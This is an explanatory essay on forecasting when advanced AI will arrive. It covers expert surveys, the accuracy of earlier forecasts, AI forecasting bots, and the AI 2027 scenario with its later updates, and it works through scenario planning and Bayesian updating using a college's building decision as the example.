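Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Ann's average is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.12.

The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

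### How the target moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey came out in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarizes the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The responses date from December 2024, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model.

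The survey has two questions about human-level AI. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of full automation of labor by 2098.

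These dates are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 56-year gap, since both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will choose. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz objected to a similar gap in the 2023 results, asking whether researchers really expected machines to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and then change little for generations. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of a puzzle when they read "task" and a surgeon when they read "occupation".

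AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers to both questions and reporting a range. It suggests a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range conveys the uncertainty better than either median, but it averages two beliefs that can't both be right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses a different target. It counts an AI system as AGI if the system is commercially available, costs at most five times as much as human labor, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before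 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

News reports can easily leave out the condition, which the experts gave an 80% chance of being met. If it is met, they gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their answers therefore imply an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Interpolating between these puts the 50% point in about 2057 or 2058. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

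Two other surveys include earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on forecasts people made in 2025. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed.

| Source | Asked | Target | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
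| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Matches a well-trained human at a wide range of intellectual tasks | In 3 to 5 years |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a system beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Better and cheaper at every occupation | 2098 |

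The respondents differ as well as the definitions, so only the two AI Impacts rows isolate the effect of wording.

The format of a question can matter as much as what it asks about. An early LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 30% for "rapid" could mean a 30% chance that all panelists will call progress rapid, or near certainty that 30% of them will. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error of this kind. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) adds that even the "slow" option described something close to AGI, so people who expected less had no suitable choice.

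Wording affects the probabilities people give, too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an experiment in which people's estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold when researchers gave examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts says that, as far as it knows, researchers have seen this effect only once.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 short-term questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters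 were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models went on to achieve:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each result is counted as an event that happened, the average Brier score is 0.50 for the experts and 0.77 for the superforecasters. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. But the three misses are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all three results.

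The panel has since made a similar error. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a note below the article, the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. Earlier models had solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added two. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but a gain of a few problems is weaker evidence about AI in general than reaching the 2030 forecast four years early suggests.

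Other forecasters have expected change too soon. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The AI Futures Project found that its 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue, and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

### From next year's scores to distant dates

The AI Futures respondents' accuracy on benchmarks gives only limited support to their median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI. People can often forecast next year's benchmark score by extending the trend line. Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive also requires judging whether test gains will carry over to real work, whether computing power will keep growing, and what level of ability counts as human-level.

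Short tests also hide errors that matter later. Someone who expects progress to be 20% slower than it is will be about ten weeks behind after one year, but five years behind after 25 years. A few noisy benchmark results are unlikely to reveal the error in time.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical forecasting. But those questions were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AI 25 years ahead. Poor short-term forecasts are still a reason for forecasters to be less confident about distant dates, even though no formula converts an error in forecasting a benchmark score into a number of years.

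### Who answers, and how they change their minds

The results of expert surveys depend on who takes part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts draws its survey sample, so the sample probably includes too few of their researchers. If the interviewees' views are typical, the survey's forecast dates may be later than those of the field as a whole.

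Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that AI Impacts' 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that its invitations did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance, 5%, of extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result, but it does not show that the people who did not respond, about 85% of those invited in 2023 and 90% in the latest round, would have given the same dates.

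Forecasters may also anchor on well-known charts. When the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, LEAP's 2026 panelists predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Doubling every seven months, the pace in METR's first study, would have taken the record to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while doubling every four months would have taken it to 6.4. The match with the seven-month trend could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if many panelists had relied on that trend. Before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

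It is reasonable to use METR's chart, which is some of the best evidence available, and the experts did not simply extend it. Their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, only a little over one doubling beyond their forecast for the end of 2026. Together, the two medians imply a doubling time of about two and a half to three years. The experts may have been allowing for bottlenecks that a trend line misses, or they may not have checked whether their two answers were consistent. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028.

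A related worry is that forecasters update too slowly. In the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, LEAP panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point. The best reply is that people should change their minds only when events surprise them, and someone who already expected rapid progress had little reason to change their rating.

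Debate doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to converge on most risks after months of discussion. They may have been stubborn, or the evidence may have been too weak to settle the matter.

Forecasters have changed their estimates more over longer periods. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This decline doesn't fit an old suspicion, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and based on limited data, that forecasters always place AGI about 15 to 25 years away. Respondents to a survey from 2012 and 2013, described in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025),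 expected a similar milestone around 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the latest AI Impacts date.

### When the forecaster is an AI system

AI systems can update a forecast every day at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on real-world events in ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores, as of October 2025, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Language models had by then overtaken the median forecast of the public. The same analysis follows bots run by Metaculus, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, through its Metaculus Cup:

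| Tournament | Rank among all participants | Rank among people who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The last column shows that the bot was below the middle of the regular participants, so its place in the top 3% in 2026 does not put it close to the best human level. Most of the people it beat had answered far fewer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was well behind the best models of 2026, so newer systems may do better.

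A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objects that ForecastBench compares one model with the median of many superforecasters, which is more accurate than a typical member of the group. A fairer test would compare one model with one person, or a group of models with a group of people. Combining models may help less than combining people, though, because models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. Good Judgment manages the superforecaster pool, so it has an interest in the answer, but the proposal is easy to test on the same questions.

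Tournament questions usually have answers within months, so winning every tournament would not show that a bot can predict when AGI will arrive. A more immediate use for such a bot would be to forecast upcoming benchmark results frequently, so that people notice sooner when their expectations are wrong.

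## Building scenarios and updating them when the evidence conflicts

Trend lines and expert surveys give dates for major advances in AI ranging from 2027 to the end of the century. People who have to decide now can't wait for that range to narrow, but they can plan with scenarios. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go. Writing several helps planners see which choices would turn out well in all of them and which depend on a guess about the pace of AI.

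### From a decision to a few stories

Planners should start with the decision they face, because it determines which parts of the future matter. Suppose a college is considering a new wing for a three-year programming course that would start in 2028. The college needs to know how many junior programmers employers will want in 2031, when the first students would graduate, but it has little reason to care whether AI proves a famous theorem.

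The college then lists the drivers, the forces that could change the answer. Some are nearly settled and belong in every scenario. Most of the people who would apply in 2028 are already at school, and AI agents already write much of the code at technology companies. The uncertain drivers are whether gains on tests carry over to messy work, whether AI speeds up AI research, whether computing power keeps growing, and how quickly employers reorganize.

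Four uncertain drivers with two outcomes each give 16 combinations, which is too many to plan for. Some also make little sense. If AI research speeds up greatly while spending on computers collapses, the story has to explain how. The college settles on three:

- **Fast:** AI speeds up its own development, and by 2029 agents do most junior programming without help.
- **Trend:** AI improves at about its recent pace, and employers want fewer juniors but still need people to specify and check the work.
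- **Slow:** Progress weakens, agents stay unreliable, and demand for juniors holds up.

The last step is to name early signs, which are results that would be likely soon in one scenario and unlikely in another. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast. Redwood wished Anthropic had made its prediction more precise and included intermediate predictions, so it worked out what would have to happen first for the forecast to come true. With these signs, people can notice that a forecast is failing before its final date.

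### A detailed path, slow diffusion and official ranges

The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a volunteer on the project, summarizes the plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, which leads by early 2028 to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and the two countries begin an arms race. The summary's subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", is a reminder that the dates in a scenario need not be its writers' best estimates.

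The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Before ChatGPT existed, he anticipated chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents. But Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the scenario's technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. For example, the US restricted chip exports to China about a year and a half earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he described did not appear. This record is a reason to take the technical forecasts in AI 2027 more seriously than its arms race.

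Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to be laid out differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace.

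The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't require AI models to stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. A model's strength or weakness is poor evidence about how fast AI will diffuse. Hanania also distinguishes improvement in models from diffusion in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that growth, jobs and daily life have changed so little.

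In a September 2026 note, Narayanan listed the steps people skip when they infer an intelligence explosion from the share of tasks they hand to AI. Delegating a task differs from automating it, automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress. His main evidence comes from programming, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet teams release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential.

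The most direct challenge to this argument is METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. But the finding concerns scores on well-specified tests, so Narayanan could reply that it does not yet show faster progress of the kind users care about. Naam disputes the cause, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend on experiments, staff and running their agents.

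Official bodies have mostly published ranges of scenarios. The OECD describes four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible over that period.

| Example | Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One dated story, backed by a quantitative model | Easy to check against events | Covers only one path |
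| *AI as Normal Technology* | Historical comparison and a theory of how technologies spread | Explains why ability and impact can diverge | Few dated predictions |
| OECD and *International AI Safety Report* | A range of paths to 2030 | Hard for a planner to overlook an extreme | Almost any result falls inside the range |

A government that has to prepare for all the official paths still needs to decide how much to spend on each. That requires a probability for each path and a way to update it.

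### Updating on results that conflict

Bayes' rule tells the college how to revise its probabilities after a new result:

new probability = old probability × likelihood / total

The likelihood is the chance of seeing that result if the scenario is true. The total is the sum of old probability × likelihood across all scenarios. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The college starts with 20% for fast, 50% for trend and 30% for slow. These are judgements, but past forecasts can inform them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This supports giving the fast scenario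 a substantial probability, though 18 months is a short record.

Suppose evaluators report that time horizons have doubled unusually fast. The college thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing in the fast scenario, 30% in the trend scenario and 10% in the slow one. A few weeks later, employers report that agents still fail at most longer jobs. The college puts the chance of this result at 10% in the fast scenario, 30% in the trend scenario and 60% in the slow one.

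| | Fast | Trend | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After the fast doubling | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| After the weak results in real work | 16% | 60% | 24% |

For the fast scenario, the first calculation is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The other two products are 0.15 and 0.03, so the total is 0.30, and the fast scenario's updated probability is 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. The order of the results doesn't matter. Together, the two results leave the ratio of fast to slow at 2 to 3, as before, and make the trend scenario more likely, because neither result was very surprising under it.

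The likelihoods determine how much each measure counts. If the time-horizon estimate were noisy, a fast doubling could easily turn up by chance, and the likelihoods might be 45%, 35% and 30%. The fast scenario would have risen only from 20% to 25%. People who argue about whether benchmarks or work records matter more could instead write down how likely a given result is under each scenario, preferably before they see it.

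Suppose another organisation then publishes a capability index that also shows rapid progress but is based on the same tests. If the college treats this as fresh evidence and uses 60%, 30% and 10% again, the probability of the fast scenario doubles from 16% to 32%. That is a mistake, because anyone who had seen the first result could have predicted the second. The right likelihoods are the chances of the new result in each scenario, given what the college already knows. These might be 95%, 90% and 85%, which would raise the probability of the fast scenario only to 17%. An index that used exactly the same data and method would not change the probabilities.

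A result that is equally likely in every scenario also should not change the probabilities of the scenarios, however impressive it is. If the college thought there was a 95% chance in all three scenarios that some new model would set a record on a programming benchmark, the record should not change how likely it considers each scenario.

Repeated surprises justify a larger change in forecasts than a single surprise. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that its author did not change his forecasts much when Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 exceeded his expectations, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed them more when Opus 4.6 exceeded his raised expectations soon afterwards. If a jump is twice as likely in one scenario as in another, one jump doubles the odds of the first scenario relative to the second, and two independent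 jumps quadruple them.

Conflicting results can also mean that a scenario is missing. None of the college's three scenarios has AI improving quickly on tests while remaining weak at real work. Suppose the college had given this split scenario a 10% probability, scaled the others down to make room, and set the likelihood of each result under it at 60%. After both results, the split scenario would have 35%, nearly as much as the trend scenario's 39%. Bayes' rule compares only the scenarios on the list, so using just the original three would have made the trend scenario look much stronger than it was.

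### From coding help to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project tries to calculate dates instead of choosing likelihoods by judgement. One milestone in its model is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The original version estimated the date from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, AI Futures Project acknowledged two problems with this. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will double faster and faster. The August version therefore also estimated the date from coding uplift and from revenue.

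Coding uplift is how many times as fast AI makes a company's engineers. With no help from AI the figure is 1, so the project assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters far more, since lowering it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower bound, adds almost two years.

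The revenue route extends a past pattern in which AI companies' revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points gained on the ECI. At 14 points a year, an automated coder is about a year away if it corresponds to ten times the leading company's revenue, and about two years away if it corresponds to a hundred times. But nobody knows the right multiple, and revenue also depends on other factors, such as how much computing power a company sells instead of using for research.

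Kokotajlo's three routes gave almost the same date, which he took as some reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because he chose the inputs for each route himself and all three rely on the same assumed growth in AI capabilities. An error in that assumption would shift all three dates in the same direction.

### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for its writers to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measure a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

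| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central run of the 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace |

The time-horizon result looks less favorable against the graph the project actually published, which contained an error. Real progress was only 0.66 times as fast as in that graph. The SWE-bench result is also hard to interpret because many of the hardest tasks were faulty.

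The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gives 75%, with a median of 84%. By July 2026 newer data had raised the project's preliminary estimate to about 75%, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%. The writers graded their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction, so others can check the grading.

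The measured pace of progress can be used to revise a scenario's dates. In the scenario, the rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. This method assumes that events will happen in the same order, only later. That assumption is already weaker because the project saw no sign of the merger of China's AI efforts described in the mid-2026 chapter.

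The measures Lifland and Kokotajlo graded do not include how well agents do ordinary research inside a company. For that work, Naam estimates that AI 2027 overstated the length of task agents can reliably do by more than a hundredfold. The project had expected real work to be harder than METR's tasks, but this is still a much worse result than its grades for revenue or time horizons.

### The forecast of November 2026

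The project's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| When | What the project was forecasting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The 2034 date comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026). It followed AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. The dates don't form a single series because they refer to different milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, because a company would have to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without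 AI. The latest forecast is therefore a bigger change than the dates suggest.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. The speedup also came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, although progress on most other measures had been slower than the scenario predicted.

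Their model works by running many simulated futures with different assumptions. To update it, they kept only the runs that had a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 and looked at what happened next in those runs. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the surviving runs were not accelerating as quickly. They compared this with several simpler methods:

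| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Keeping only the matching runs is a form of Bayesian updating in which the likelihood is 1 for a match and 0 for everything else. This treats 1.7 as certain, although METR's estimate was very uncertain. Suppose the model gives a large speedup a 4% chance, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. METR's report then raises the chance that the speedup is real to 25%, whereas a strict filter would raise it to 100%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence besides the report, so their figure should be higher than 25%. But when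 a result is this surprising, forecasters should ask whether the measurement or the model is wrong, and the project was still examining why its model had not predicted it.

The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests, because most of the methods use data from one company. The people who became alarmed in November may not have reached their views independently either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several prominent figures who fear disaster within a year or so, but it notes that they belong to a small circle and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence.

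Zvi Mowshowitz found the report convincing but did not accept the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many of the changes were late corrections, since companies had been describing a similar speedup for months. The criticism is fair for anyone who ignored those statements, but companies that sell AI have an interest in making it sound powerful, so an outside investigation deserves more weight.

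More data can widen a forecast, though it should usually narrow it. AI Futures Project told a reader that evidence of slower progress could make its forecast of the date less certain, because the possibilities would then spread over many more years.

### Signs that separate the scenarios now

The most useful signs for 2027 are ones that the scenarios disagree about and that don't all come from the same tests. The thresholds below are rough:

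| Sign by the end of 2027 | Fast | Trend | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in the best public ECI score | 20 points or more | About 14 | Under 8 |
| 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks (about 16 minutes in October 2026) | Over 2 hours | 30 to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Companies that speed up | Several | Mainly Anthropic | None for long |
| People's part in AI research | Mostly oversight | Ideas, choices and checking | Frequent repairs as well |
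| New software and other finished products | Clearly more, and better | Modest gains | Little change |

OpenAI's 80% horizon would pass two hours if it doubled every four months, as horizons on METR's tasks have done. It has barely grown so far, so even an hour would be a marked improvement. If the ECI rises by 20 points while this horizon stays near 20 minutes, the split scenario becomes the best explanation.

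The sign that best separates AI 2027 from *AI as Normal Technology* is how much AI research still depends on people. Anthropic rates how far AI has automated its research tasks, and Narayanan notes that the top level is still at 0%. He expects no sudden change even if AI can do every task in most office jobs, as long as people still connect the tasks. He would be much more concerned by a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people.

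Other news is less informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it might be about to meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If Anthropic announces that it has, the announcement will probably rely on much of the same internal data as METR's report, so it should add little. New benchmark records and a gradual rise in the share of firms using AI are likely in nearly every scenario, so they do little to distinguish between them.

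### Vivid stories and precise numbers

Marcus has called AI 2027 a work of fiction, and a good story can make a forecast seem more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. If a scenario has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 11%. Yet people often find a more detailed story more likely. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break in relations for any reason.

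Details make a scenario testable, but they can also make it seem more likely than it is. Nobody could have graded AI 2027 without its dated revenue and benchmark figures. Planners can keep this benefit and limit the harm by writing every scenario in equal detail and giving probabilities to the broad outcomes instead of the plots. For example, "Agents do most junior programming by 2029" can happen in thousands of ways, most of them without a stolen model.

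Another objection is that probabilities suggest knowledge nobody has. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures model had 33 parameters, and that one of them, which controls whether horizons double faster and faster, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight parameters, which makes it easier to understand but doesn't make its assumptions correct.

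Refusing to give numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A college that builds the wing has acted as if the fast scenario were unlikely, whether or not it wrote down a percentage. What it can do is check whether its decision depends on more precision than it has. Suppose it expects these gains and losses, in millions of dollars:

| Choice | Fast | Trend | Slow | Average at 16%, 60%, 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
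| Build the wing | −8 | 3 | 6 | 1.96 |
| Rent rooms and offer shorter courses | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1.76 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building has the highest average result. But if the trend scenario stays at 60% and the fast scenario rises from 16% to more than 18%, renting is better, and nobody can estimate the chance of rapid AI progress to within two percentage points. If the college had counted the duplicate index as new evidence, building would have had an average loss of $280,000.

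Renting would fall at most $3 million short of the best choice, whereas building could fall $8 million short and doing nothing $6 million. At the college's current probabilities, this protection costs about $200,000 on average. Renting also lets the college wait for better evidence and build later, a benefit the table doesn't include.

Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans for advanced AI. A plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, or if it assumes that arrival and has no fallback. For an employer, this favors short contracts with AI suppliers and training that stays useful whichever tasks AI takes over. For a government, it favors getting independent evaluators access to AI companies' data before it knows which scenario is coming, because evaluators would be useful in every scenario and may take years to train.
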